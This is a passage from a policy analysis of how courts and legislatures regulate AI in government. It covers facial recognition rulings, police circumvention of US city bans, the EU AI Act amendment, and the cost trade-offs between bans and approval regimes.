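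The judges found neither side's percentage relevant. A policy must be clear enough to count as law, whether it covers one street or most of a city. This is a sensible reading of the test, but it means that a policy can pass and still permit a lot of surveillance. By Big Brother Watch's count, the Met scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025.

The reasoning about longer watchlists is less convincing. The Met may add some people to a watchlist, such as those wanted by the courts, without any reason to expect them nearby. Holgate and Farbey reasoned that these extra names don't increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by, whom the cameras would scan anyway. But the judgment also reports a laboratory test in which the software wrongly matched about one passer-by in 60,000 against a list of 1,000 names, and one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000. Longer lists therefore produce more false matches. The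 Met has since raised the score needed for an alert, and it recorded only 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025. The risk of a false match is therefore much lower now than in that test, though it still grows with the length of the list.

### What the narrow claim left undecided

The claimants accepted that the police had the power to use live facial recognition, and they didn't argue that its use was unnecessary or disproportionate. The court therefore decided only whether the policy was clear enough, and didn't test fairness or accuracy. Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* reports that the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, nevertheless said afterwards that the judgment showed "fairness, accuracy and accountability" had been part of the design from the beginning.

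*Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks should*, by Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, lists the issues that the judges noticed but could not resolve. Thompson's lawyers had "no more than faintly asserted" that the cameras might be used disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. They did not challenge the laboratory test, which had found no statistically significant racial difference at the threshold the Met then used. Two watchlists of identical length suggested that police had reused one list in different places, but the claim was about the wording of the policy, not whether officers followed it.

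The academics also doubt that the cameras are effective. According to figures from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the average deployment identified 0.06% of the people on its watchlist, or six from a list of 10,000. Six arrests for serious crimes might still justify a day's work, but a proportionality review would have to compare them with what the same officers could have achieved without the cameras.

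The judges also refused to consider permanent cameras, calling the issue speculative, although the Met had recently installed some in Croydon. William Page, a legal academic writing for Inforrm, argues that the policy mainly covers mobile deployments and will need amending as police add the technology to fixed cameras. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Croydon pilot scanned over 470,000 people and led to 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people scanned. The Met planned to install similar cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026.

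In November the Met also began a six-month trial that lets 100 officers use their phones to identify people, according to Privacy International (2026). Unlike a street camera, which scans everyone who passes, an officer with a phone chooses whom to scan. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a British stop-and-search power that officers could use on a hunch. A policy for phone scans should therefore state what an officer must suspect before scanning someone.

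Thompson said he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for it. As of early December 2026 there was no public report that a court had granted or refused permission to appeal, so an agency that wants to rely on the judgment should check its status. Parliament may also change the law before any appeal is decided. The Home Office has consulted on a dedicated law, and conceded that an ordinary person would currently have to read four pieces of legislation, along with police guidance and other documents, to understand the rules.

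### Fraud scores and police databases

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI (system risk indication), which was closer to the housing score. It let Dutch authorities combine up to 17 categories of data, including tax, benefit, housing and debt records, to flag people for possible fraud investigations. They used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them.

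The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a good enough reason to use data in this way. But neither the court nor the people flagged could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. The court held that the law did not fairly balance fraud prevention against private life, and declared the SyRI provisions not binding. The Dutch court decided the case on proportionality, a test South Wales Police had passed, and left open whether the law was clear enough, the test the police had failed.

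The ruling stopped SyRI but did not ban fraud scores, and the government did not appeal. A new law with independent checks and a disclosed model might meet the court's test. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a broader data-sharing law that critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI". An agency can reduce the risk that people will game the model by showing it in full to an independent auditor and a court, while telling the public which kinds of data it uses.

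Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave legislatures more detailed instructions in February 2023, when it ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police search and link large stores of data automatically. Hesse did this with software from Palantir. The court held that such analysis can reveal much more about a person than the separate records do, and that the intrusion grows with the amount and sensitivity of the data, the power of the method and the number of uninvolved people affected.

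A legislature can therefore either allow far-reaching analysis only where specific facts point to a danger to something as important as life or liberty, or restrict the data and methods and let the police act on weaker grounds. For example, searching existing burglary reports for the same kind of broken lock needs much less justification than building profiles that include witnesses and victims. Neither Hamburg nor Hesse had limited its police enough in either way. The court struck down Hamburg's provision at once but let Hesse keep using its own, under temporary limits, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

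The German approach is the most useful of these for anyone drafting an approval regime, because it shows an agency what to change after a refusal. German courts also consider how many people a system affects without cause, which the British judges in Bridges declined to do.

### Why two courts excluded self-learning systems

The French Constitutional Council went further in decision 2018-765 DC, which bars administrative decisions based solely on algorithms that revise their own rules unchecked. Officials can't explain such a decision to the person concerned if the rules may have changed since it was made and nobody has checked the new ones.

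The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reached a similar result in June 2022, in case C-817/19. Under an EU directive, airlines give governments data on their passengers, which a special unit compares with police databases and with "pre-determined" criteria meant to pick out unknown suspects. The court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It held that "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

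The court also relied on the opacity of such systems. Human reviewers had found that at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019 were false. If reviewers can't tell why the system flagged a passenger, they have little basis for rejecting the match. The passenger then can't contest the match properly, and a judge can't decide whether it was lawful. A long list of conditions wouldn't have solved this, because the conditions depended on people understanding the result.

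Both exclusions are narrow. The French rule does not stop officials from using a self-learning system as one source among several. However, the CJEU's later SCHUFA ruling could make a score subject to EU limits if officials nearly always follow it. Neither exclusion clearly covers a model that engineers train once, test and then freeze.

Better explanation methods would therefore solve only part of the problem. A neural network may be impossible to understand even when its rules are frozen. A simple points table is easy to understand, but if it adjusts itself every night, it may no longer contain the rule that flagged a passenger by the time she complains. An agency can already deal with changing rules by approving each version and keeping a copy. Software that is hard to understand needs explanations that are true as well as clear. If the explanation for a flag is that the passenger paid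 cash for a one-way ticket, changing those two facts should change the result. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, and it may do more harm than no explanation because a reviewer is likely to believe it.

If explanations passed that test reliably, the argument from opacity would lose most of its force. The exclusions would not end automatically, because the word "pre-determined" would remain in the directive until the EU changed it, and the French Council would have to reconsider its position or find that the agency's control was now good enough. But both courts objected to something that engineers may be able to fix, so these rulings are a weak basis for a permanent ban.

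### Judges who use AI themselves

In ruling T-323 of August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered whether a judge had denied the parties a fair process by letting software decide the case for him. The judge, in Cartagena, had to rule on whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's therapy. He asked ChatGPT about the law and copied its answers into his judgment of January 2023.

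The court found that he had not, because he had reached his decision and worked out his reasons before consulting ChatGPT. It allowed judges to use generative AI, but held that AI may not replace them in assessing facts and evidence, interpreting the law or deciding the case. Judges must disclose their use of it, check its output and protect personal data. The court also ordered the council that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines, and the council did so that December.

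The ruling bars AI from judging and sets conditions for every other use. Its weak point is proving that the judge decided before consulting the chatbot. Any judge can claim to have done so, and a judgment that contains a chatbot's answers doesn't reliably show when the judge decided. A court system could settle this by having judges save a dated draft of their reasoning before they open the tool, which would also show whether the answers had changed the result.

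### A checklist for an agency seeking approval

The law firm behind CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* calls the British judgment "a practical roadmap" for a lawful policy. It is a good guide to clarity, but an agency also has to prepare for the questions that nobody asked in that case. Before proposing its score for choosing inspections, the housing agency should be able to answer these:

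1. **Which law gives us the power?** Name the provision. Common-law powers were enough for British police cameras, but other countries may require a specific statute, especially for combining databases.
2. **What may we use the score for?** Publish a closed list of purposes. "Choosing which claims to inspect for overpayment" is clear, while "supporting the agency's work" would allow almost anything.
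3. **Whom may it select, and when?** Set criteria that another official could apply with the same result. Delete any category for "other persons of interest".
4. **Have we limited the data to what we need?** Rent and income records may be justified for every claim. Bank transactions should require specific grounds to suspect a particular claimant.
5. **Would something less intrusive work?** Compare the score with random inspections or a reminder letter, and keep the results. Count everyone whose records the system will process, even if a local court might not.
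6. **Have we tested for bias ourselves?** A supplier's assurance isn't enough. If the supplier won't allow a test, choose another one.
7. **Can we explain one family's result?** Keep the version of the model that produced it, the data it used and an explanation that the agency has checked.
8. **Does the impact assessment admit the intrusion?** An assessment that begins by denying any effect on private life may be worthless in court.
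9. **Do we follow our own policy?** Record who approved each use and why. Test a sample of those records every year, because the next claimant may challenge the practice instead of the wording.

An agency that can't answer the seventh question should not rely on its answers to the others to win approval. It could still use a simpler model that it can explain.

### When an agency ignores a ban

A ban is easier for a judge to apply than a set of conditions. The British judges needed 231 paragraphs to decide whether the Met's policy was clear enough. If a statute forbids officials to see an AI score before ending a family's benefit, a judge may be able to decide the case quickly from the agency's logs.

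Once a claimant proves a breach, a court can usually cancel the decision and order the agency to decide again lawfully. Depending on the country, it may also forbid further use of the AI system, award damages, or punish officials who disobey its order. In Britain a court can declare that an Act of Parliament violates human rights but can't strike the Act down, so a ban in an ordinary statute lasts only until Parliament repeals it.

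Judges can't look for breaches themselves, so someone has to discover the use, find a lawyer and raise the right points. A family that doesn't know about a score won't do any of this. Even claimants who win may gain little. The declaration in Bridges did not undo 500,000 scans, and the California court that ruled for Anthropic left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere. In England and Wales, a judge must normally refuse a remedy if the result for the claimant would very probably have been much the same without the breach. The Met raised this argument in the Thompson case, but the judges didn't need to rule on it.

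That last rule could defeat a ban on AI. An agency that illegally let software end a family's benefit might show that an official would have ended it too. If the legislature banned the software because it wants a person to make such decisions, the software's accuracy should be no defence. A clause that gives the software's decisions no effect should therefore say that it applies even if an official would have decided the same way.

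## Enforcing a ban against evasion and repeal

A court can enforce a ban only while it is still law, and only against breaches that somebody has discovered. American cities have had trouble keeping bans in law and discovering breaches since May 2019, when San Francisco became the first to forbid its police and other departments to use facial recognition. The city's supervisors worried about false matches and racial discrimination. The ordinance also objected to "continuous government monitoring", as Ellis quotes in *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. Better software might reduce the first two problems but would make such monitoring easier.

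### How many bans remain

By the end of 2020 about 18 US cities had banned police use of facial recognition, and five more did so in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. No city passed a ban in 2022 or 2023, and some cities repealed existing bans.

States also retreated from their bans. Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 but ended the ban in July 2022, allowing limited uses. California's Senate failed to make the state's temporary ban permanent, leaving it to expire at the end of 2022. Vermont, which had banned nearly all police use, added an exception in 2021 for investigating child sex crimes, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*.

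In May 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted 21 cities or counties, plus Vermont, that had voted for a ban. The count may include bans that councils later repealed, and there seems to be no published count for 2026. About 20 surviving local bans is a reasonable estimate.

Bans that cover only live facial recognition have spread further. In May 2025, the association counted such bans in four states and in at least 19 cities in nine other states. Virginia, one of the four, gave up its wider ban but still forbids live identification.

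### New Orleans bans the technology, then permits it

In November 2020 a local news site, The Lens, revealed that New Orleans police had been getting facial recognition results from the state police and the FBI. For years the city had denied using the technology. It had recently told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that the police department "does not employ facial recognition software", which was true only because the software belonged to other agencies. The police chief, Shaun Ferguson, said he hadn't known his officers had access to it.

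The city council passed a ban that December by six votes to one. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020) reports that the ban covered four technologies and barred officials from using "information derived from" them. However, the city could still use facial recognition evidence that was not "generated by, with the knowledge of, or at the request of" any city official. The council had also removed the approval procedures and regular reports that an earlier draft required, so it had few ways to check whether the police obeyed.

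The ban lasted about 19 months. By May 2022, reported homicides over two years were 67% higher than in the previous two, and Ferguson said the police needed every tool. In July the council voted four to two to allow facial recognition for 39 listed crimes, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

Some council members had wanted the ban to last until the police had a full policy or the technology became more reliable and less biased. But the council turned against the ban because killings rose. Nobody had shown that the ban caused the rise, which began while the police still had access to the technology through the state and the FBI. According to the ACLU of Louisiana's *ACLU Louisiana issues statement after New Orleans City Council reverses surveillance*, the police and the new ordinance's sponsors admitted they had no evidence that facial recognition would reduce violence.

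Two weeks later the council added conditions. It had planned to make officers get a judge's permission for each search, but it had not secured the judges' agreement, and they objected that nobody had explained the technology to them. The council dropped the requirement and only urged the court to accept a role in receiving information about searches, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

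The remaining conditions were fairly strict. Officers had to send a still image to a state "fusion center", where several law enforcement agencies share information. Trained examiners at the center returned a match only if at least two agreed. The police had to report their searches to the council every quarter and could not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool".

In the first nine months, officers made 15 facial recognition requests, 14 for Black men and one for a Black woman. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) reports that the department cancelled one request and refused another because identity fraud was not a violent crime. The other 13 led to no arrests. Thirteen searches are weak evidence that the tool was useless, since the true rate could still have been one arrest in five searches. But with only 15 requests in nine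 months, even that rate would have had little effect on crime. Politico found three false matches in the police's records. The police replied that they had arrested nobody on a match alone.

Councilman Eugene Green defended the rule, saying that one solved crime in ten years would be a victory if there was no abuse. But by then, some officers had found a faster system.

### Live alerts from Project NOLA

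Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the non-profit Project NOLA in 2009. It has access to about 5,000 cameras on bars, churches, homes and other buildings in New Orleans. In early 2023 it began adding cameras with live facial recognition, and it now has about 200. When one of these cameras found a match, an app on officers' phones showed the person's name and location.

The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) reports that this went on for about two years. Lagarde's group claimed a part in at least 34 arrests, while the official procedure had contributed to one since October 2022. At least four of the people arrested with the network's help faced only nonviolent charges. The police left all these cases out of their reports to the council, and most of the arrest reports the newspaper obtained didn't mention a facial recognition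 match.

The police chief, now Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025 after a captain raised concerns. The newspaper had begun asking for records that February. The district attorney, Jason Williams, saw no breach because he considered a call from Lagarde no different from a call from a neighbour looking out of her window. That comparison fails when the police asked for the tip. For example, a detective investigating a snatched phone sent Lagarde pictures of the suspect. Lagarde found better footage by searching for the man's clothes, identified him by his face and added him to the watchlist. The cameras spotted him a few days later.

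Green and another council member, Oliver Thomas, then proposed to legalise live recognition by the police and contracted partners, under new reporting rules. Supporters pointed to a jailbreak in May, when the network found two escapees within minutes, according to the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face value*. The jailbreak came a month after the suspension, which had stopped the automatic alerts but not calls from Lagarde's staff.

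Opponents feared that federal immigration officers would gain access to a city system, because a state law requires local officials to help those officers. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that Thomas withdrew the proposal in August 2025 after several postponements, saying through a spokesperson that it needed more study.

The practice continued after the suspension and the failed proposal. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails showing that officers were still sending Lagarde photos in November 2025. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the technology, and he only presumes that the requests continued into 2026. The police dismissed a complaint about the emails, saying that asking Project NOLA to find someone wasn't a "use" of facial recognition. In December, Lagarde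 told NPR that he still sent the police "unsolicited" tips about people he knew they were looking for.

Both kinds of rule failed in New Orleans. The council repealed the ban once murders rose, and officers ignored the conditions that replaced it. Agaro (2025) argues in *Project Dystopia* that the city should restore the ban because its police could not follow even modest limits. A ban would at least remove some excuses, since the original's words "information derived from" clearly covered an alert on an officer's phone. But officers who hid their alerts from the council under the conditions could also hide them under a ban, and the city relied on the police to report themselves under both rules.

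### How police get around a ban

Officers in San Francisco and Austin avoided their cities' bans by asking other forces for help. According to Washington Post reporter MacMillan (2024), San Francisco's police requested at least five searches from outside agencies after 2019, none of which produced a match. A department spokesman said the requests were unauthorised and broke the law, but the city did not penalise the department. In a later lawsuit, a non-profit group accused the police of repeatedly breaking the ban.

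Austin's council had foreseen this risk. Its 2020 resolution also barred "information obtained" from facial recognition, unless the city manager approved its use in a case of imminent danger. Even so, Austin officers received at least 13 search results from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, and had explicitly asked for at least six. One detective wrote that the robbery unit had recommended a Leander officer who could run searches.

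San Francisco's breaches came to light through a yearly report on surveillance technology, in which police had to list their searches. MacMillan uncovered Austin's through records requests and confidential sources, so Austin had a good clause but no routine way to find out whether officers obeyed it.

Unrequested leads are harder to deal with. A regional intelligence centre in Northern California sends police a name whenever its analysts get a match. Its director, Mike Sena, said that if he identifies a possible murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it". San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, alleged that the city's police exploited this by sending pictures of suspects to neighbouring forces, which might then run the search unasked. The department called that a conspiracy theory.

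Police may also read a ban narrowly. The police chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, argued that the local ban allowed officers to use other agencies' facial recognition results. An ACLU lawyer told The Markup that the ban forbade spending even staff time on facial recognition (*Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans*, 2021). In New Orleans the argument was about the word "use". Federal agencies have similarly avoided conditions by reclassifying their systems. Police can also search by clothing or build instead of by face. The 2020 New Orleans ban covered this as "characteristic tracking", but a ban that mentions only faces would not.

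The table gives a clause and an audit for each of these routes.

| Route | Clause | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Another agency runs the search | Officers may not request, receive or act on a result, whoever runs the search | Look for suspects' photos in outgoing email, and ask neighbouring forces for their search logs |
| Another agency sends an unrequested lead | The officer must log it and pass it to a named supervisor, who may release it only for listed serious crimes | Count leads by sender, since frequent ones suggest an arrangement |
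| A private group runs the cameras | The ban applies with or without a contract or payment, and officers may not give the group photos or use its app | Check police phones for the app, and compare the group's public posts with arrest reports |
| The tool or the act gets another name | Cover any software that identifies, finds or follows a person by face, body or clothes, and define "use" to include asking for a result | Have an outside technician try every video tool the police have |
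| Officers leave the search out of the file | Every arrest report must state how the police first identified the suspect, and the defence must receive it | Trace the first lead in a random sample of arrests |

The first clause follows advice from the EFF, a digital rights group, which warns that officers who can't use the technology may ask others to use it for them. The second clause is a compromise. If the police had to ignore the name of a likely murderer, the public would probably turn against the ban, but if they could act freely on every lead they hadn't requested, neighbouring forces would soon learn which leads to send without being asked. The supervisor should publish the number of leads released and require independent evidence before any arrest.

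The New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* (2022), a draft revision of its manual, contains part of the third remedy. It would make officers log requests that go through "any outside entity", along with the approving supervisor's name and whether an arrest followed. It would also let police use facial recognition to locate people as well as identify them, so officers would have to log the searches they request from Project NOLA, but many of those searches would be allowed. The draft doesn't clearly cover tips that police didn't request.

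Someone outside the police needs to carry out the audits, and any breaches they find need to have consequences. A city could let an inspector general suspend an officer's access to shared databases, and let people sue for a fixed sum if the police search for them unlawfully. Throwing out evidence from a banned search would deter more officers, but it could free a guilty person and reduce support for the ban. Prosecutors might still have a case if they could prove it without the search.

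### What is known about crime and wrongful arrests

There is some evidence that facial recognition reduces crime. A 2024 study by Johnson and colleagues compared 268 US cities over the years up to 2020 and found that violent crime and homicide fell in cities whose police adopted the technology, relative to the others. By 2020, 54 of the cities used it, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

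The design is reasonable, but cities that buy facial recognition may also buy cameras or hire detectives at about the same time, and the study can't fully separate the effects. Public information about which police forces use facial recognition can be wrong, as it was in New Orleans. The data end when most bans were new, so the study shows little about what happens when a city stops using the technology. A police force that runs 20 searches a year could hardly change a city's murder rate with them.

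Wrongful arrests are equally hard to measure. By May 2025 reporters had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The true number is probably higher, because police seldom mention the technology in their reports and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell the defence about it. Of the seven people known a year earlier, six were Black. Randal Reid, a Georgia man who had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail after the technology misidentified him as a suspect there.

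An error rate can't be calculated from these cases because nobody counts the searches that state and local police run. Eight wrongful arrests from a million searches would be a much better record than eight from 10,000. Ferguson argued that eyewitnesses who see a picture in the news also name innocent people, and no figures show which method is worse.

Laboratory results don't settle the question either. Facial recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods when the photographs are clear, according to *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025). But police often have only a blurred image of a face from a badly placed camera. The first search under New Orleans's 2022 rule failed because of a low-quality photo.

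False matches also pose a particular danger because the software finds people who look like the suspect. A witness shown such a person in a line-up may well pick him, and the police then appear to have two pieces of evidence when they have one. The New Orleans draft deals with this by forbidding an arrest based only on a match and a line-up. A city that permits facial recognition should copy that clause.

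Better evidence would require an experiment. Cities could choose at random which unsolved violent crimes with a usable image get a facial recognition search. If police normally solve 40% of such cases and facial recognition raises the figure to 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At the rate New Orleans made requests in 2022 and 2023, one city would need almost 40 years to collect enough cases, so many cities would have to take part. They should record every wrong match and every stop that followed one.

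Such a study would help a city whose concerns are false matches and wrongful arrests. If the goal is to stop the state from tracking people, the study would only show how many crimes go unsolved because of the ban. Research on searches of still images also shows very little about live alerts, for which neither Project NOLA nor the police have published error figures.

### Surviving a rise in crime

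When murders rose in New Orleans, the council had almost no figures on how much its ban had hindered investigations, so it had little evidence to weigh against the police chief's claim to need every tool. A council can prepare for that debate when it passes a ban by requiring the police to record each serious case in which they have a clear image of a suspect but no name. If there are five such cases a year, the ban can't explain a 67% rise in homicides, but 200 may give the council good reason to reconsider it.

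A narrow exception may also protect the rest of a ban from repeal. Vermont kept most of its law by allowing searches in child sex cases, whereas New Orleans went from a full ban to allowing searches for 39 crimes in one vote. An exception needs a closed list of crimes and someone outside the police to approve each search, and the council should get that person to agree to the role before it votes.

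## Keeping the rule as AI improves and budgets tighten

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act, postponing most of the duties for high-risk systems but keeping all of its bans. Because the amendment dealt with both kinds of rule, it is the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of how well each lasts.

### What the EU postponed and what it kept

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Many of the areas affected are state functions, including education, public services, policing, migration and justice, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The reason given in the regulation's preamble is that suppliers were still waiting for technical standards that would help them comply, and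 member states were late in setting up supervisory authorities.

The EU kept its eight existing bans and added two. One covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, and the other "nudifier" tools, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Both apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

This is weaker evidence for bans than it seems, because it doesn't show that the EU would keep a ban that stopped a ministry from saving money. The old bans had applied since February 2025, so to weaken them the EU would have had to legalise something like social scoring. Postponing a duty that had not yet started was much easier. The bans are also narrow and cost most authorities almost nothing to obey, whereas the high-risk duties require testing, documentation and trained staff. The two new bans don't limit any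 state function, and police may still lawfully generate abuse material to investigate crime.

Two details do favour bans. First, a ban can start without technical standards or assessors, while an approval regime needs both, and a delay in either gives legislators a reason to postpone it. Second, the EU weakened a duty that was already in force: organisations had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore not quite right that nothing already in force was rolled back.

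The whole amendment took less than eight months from proposal to signature. A future majority could use the same procedure to repeal a ban.

### How better AI weakens each rule

In the earlier example, banning a good system that gets 4% of 100,000 cases wrong costs €11m a year in avoidable errors and staff time. If the best systems got only 1% wrong, the same ban would cost €17m a year. Too many mistakes would then no longer be a reason to ban the software. A legislature that banned it because it wanted a person to answer for each decision would still have that reason, but would have to justify the higher cost.

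An approval weakens because the system the reviewer tested is soon replaced. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested 18 models, 16 of which had come out after question collection ended in late July. Google had also retired another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and was redirecting requests for it to its successor. An agency that had approved the old model could have ended up using the new one without ordering it.

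Evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one, either. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful models.

### Why a high test score doesn't settle approval

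Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that need the same skill but differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. The researchers asked each model every question six times and used the results to estimate how often it would be right on one try, on four tries at the same question, and on all 16 tries across a group.

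The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. At that rate, they would get 2,000 to 4,000 of 100,000 cases wrong. On average, they answered 86% of questions correctly on all 16 tries. The table applies their averages to 100,000 cases, as if each case were one of the questions.

| What the model has to do | Average | Meaning for 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Be right on one try | 96.9% | About 3,100 wrong decisions |
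| Be right at least once in four tries | 97.8% | About 2,200 cases are wrong every time |
| Be right on all four tries | 95.5% | About 4,500 cases are wrong at least once |
| Be right on all 16 tries across four similar cases | 85.8% | About 3,600 of 25,000 groups contain at least one error |

The 86% measures whether a model treats similar cases alike, so it doesn't mean 14,000 wrong decisions. This consistency matters a great deal to an agency. If two families have the same income and rent, a decision that changes with the order of the sentences in their letters is unfair, even if the overall error rate is low.

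If an agency ran each case four times and sent any disagreement to an official, it would remove less than a third of the errors, even if the official settled every disagreement correctly. The remaining errors are in cases the model gets wrong all four times.

The researchers chose questions that had tripped up earlier models, so the rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary casework. People working without a calculator got 91% right on the original version of each question, so the test doesn't show that officials would do better. Visual errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, so an office that works from typed records would probably have fewer problems than one that reads scanned forms and photographs. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail and solved a familiar version of the problem or accepted a false premise. A benefits agency should check for that mistake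 whenever the legislature amends a rule.

An approval should name the model's reasoning setting as well as its version. Customers can choose how much reasoning many models do before answering, and less reasoning usually costs less. Moving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort raised its single-try error rate from 4.4% to 9.1%. An agency short of money could therefore double its errors while still using the approved model.

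### Approving each new version

Full approval for every version would take a lot of staff. The 26 reviewers in the earlier estimate for Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security could give each system one 30-day review a year. If the model behind each system changed three times a year, the two departments would need 77 reviewers.

It would cost less to do one full review a year and a five-day test of each later version, which would take about 34 reviewers. The test would run the new version on a fixed set of the agency's own cases, including copies with the names and the order of facts changed. If the new version decided more than 1% of them differently, the agency would keep the old version until a full review was finished. The EU's amendment makes part of this testing easier by letting agencies that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias where strictly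 necessary. Previously, the Act allowed only suppliers to do this.

Re-approval also gives agencies a reason to keep an outdated model. Under the EU's transitional rule, a type of high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Agencies may then put off improvements that would trigger a full assessment. The 2024 Act limited this problem by requiring older systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An approving body could limit it further by making every approval expire, whether or not the model has changed.

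### Savings targets that come before the software

In October 2026 the Dutch government announced that it would cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15% of the total, as part of a drive to use AI. The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026) reports that the government wants to save €900m a year by 2027 and €3.5bn by 2035. The cabinet will present its AI plans early in 2027, so it has set the savings targets before showing what software would do the work. A reviewer who later rejects a system will also be giving up savings that the finance ministry has already counted.

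The cuts fall hardest on ministries, inspectorates and agencies. Losing inspectors is a particular problem if they are the ones who would check the AI. Police and defence are exempt, so the plan at least keeps staff in the services where their power to refuse an order matters most. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) doubt the plan because many tasks are still hard to automate. AI may also lead to many more complaints, which someone would have to answer.

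The British government set its departments a general efficiency and savings target of 2%. They delivered £16bn in 2025–26, or 4.1% of the relevant budgets, according to HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026). The Treasury doesn't count a cut as an efficiency if it is meant to make a service worse, so a department that bought cheap software and unintentionally made more wrong decisions could still report an efficiency.

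A reorganisation can also invalidate an approval, even if the software stays the same. *Technology cannot replace trust* (Civil Service World, July 2026) criticised an "AI-enabled" restructure at Britain's Department for Business and Trade as change "by stealth". If a restructure removes the officials meant to check an AI system, the system no longer meets the conditions of its approval, but an approving body that reviews only software won't find out. A change in staffing should trigger a new review, just as a change of model does.

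Pressure from a backlog is harder to dismiss, because people may lose their homes while waiting a year for housing benefit. An approving body should count that harm when it considers refusing approval. It should also ask whether hiring temporary staff would clear the backlog sooner.

Much of the saving from AI may not require it to decide anything about a person. Bolton and Ainsley (2026), in *Government may need to rethink its search area*, argue that automating contact with the public saves less than departments expect, and that AI in the back office will probably save more. They work for a consultancy, Baringa, so they have an interest in such projects. Back-office work can also include deciding claims, but if they are right about tasks such as filing and payroll, a legislature could keep AI out of individual decisions and still get much of the saving.

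### The earlier example over ten years

The earlier calculation assumed that neither rule would change, but pressure can weaken both. Suppose again that an agency replaces its system every two years, gaining €22m from a good one or losing €42m from a bad one over that time. At first, 20% of approved systems are bad, but under pressure, reviewers approve more bad ones in each round.

A ban has some chance of repeal at the end of each year. After repeal, the agency buys systems without any review. Half of the systems on offer are bad, and the agency loses €5m a year on average. All these figures are invented.

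| Rule | Average result over ten years |
|---|---|
| Approval, with the bad share staying at 20% | +€46m |
| Approval, with the bad share rising by 5 points each round, to 40% | +€14m |
| Approval, with the bad share rising by 10 points each round, up to 50% | −€12m |
| Ban that nobody repeals | €0 |
| Ban with a 2% yearly chance of repeal | −€4m |
| Ban with a 10% yearly chance of repeal | −€17m |
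| Ban with a 10% yearly chance of repeal, followed by approval with a 20% bad share | +€16m |

In the second row, the agency starts to lose money after six years, when the bad share passes 34%, but the total doesn't show this because it includes the early gains. An approving body should therefore publish results for each round. The result in the third row is worse than that of a ban that is hard to repeal and better than that of one that is easy to repeal, so the choice depends partly on which rule would weaken faster.

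Nobody has measured either rate well. If about 20 of the 23 American city bans on police facial recognition in place in 2021 still stand, cities have repealed roughly 3% of them a year. The number still standing is uncertain, though, and New Orleans gave up its ban after 19 months.

In this example, the result depends more on what replaces a ban than on how long the ban lasts. The last two bans in the table have the same chance of repeal, but the result is €33m better for the one that is replaced by competent approval. A legislature can write into the ban that the use will need approval if the ban ever ends. A later legislature could delete that sentence too, but it would have to do so openly.

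Making a ban harder to repeal is most valuable where a bad system would do the most damage. Cutting the yearly chance of repeal from 10% to 2% saves €13m in this example. If the loss from a bad system were a hundred times larger, the same cut would save about €2.75bn.

### Five ways to make a rule last

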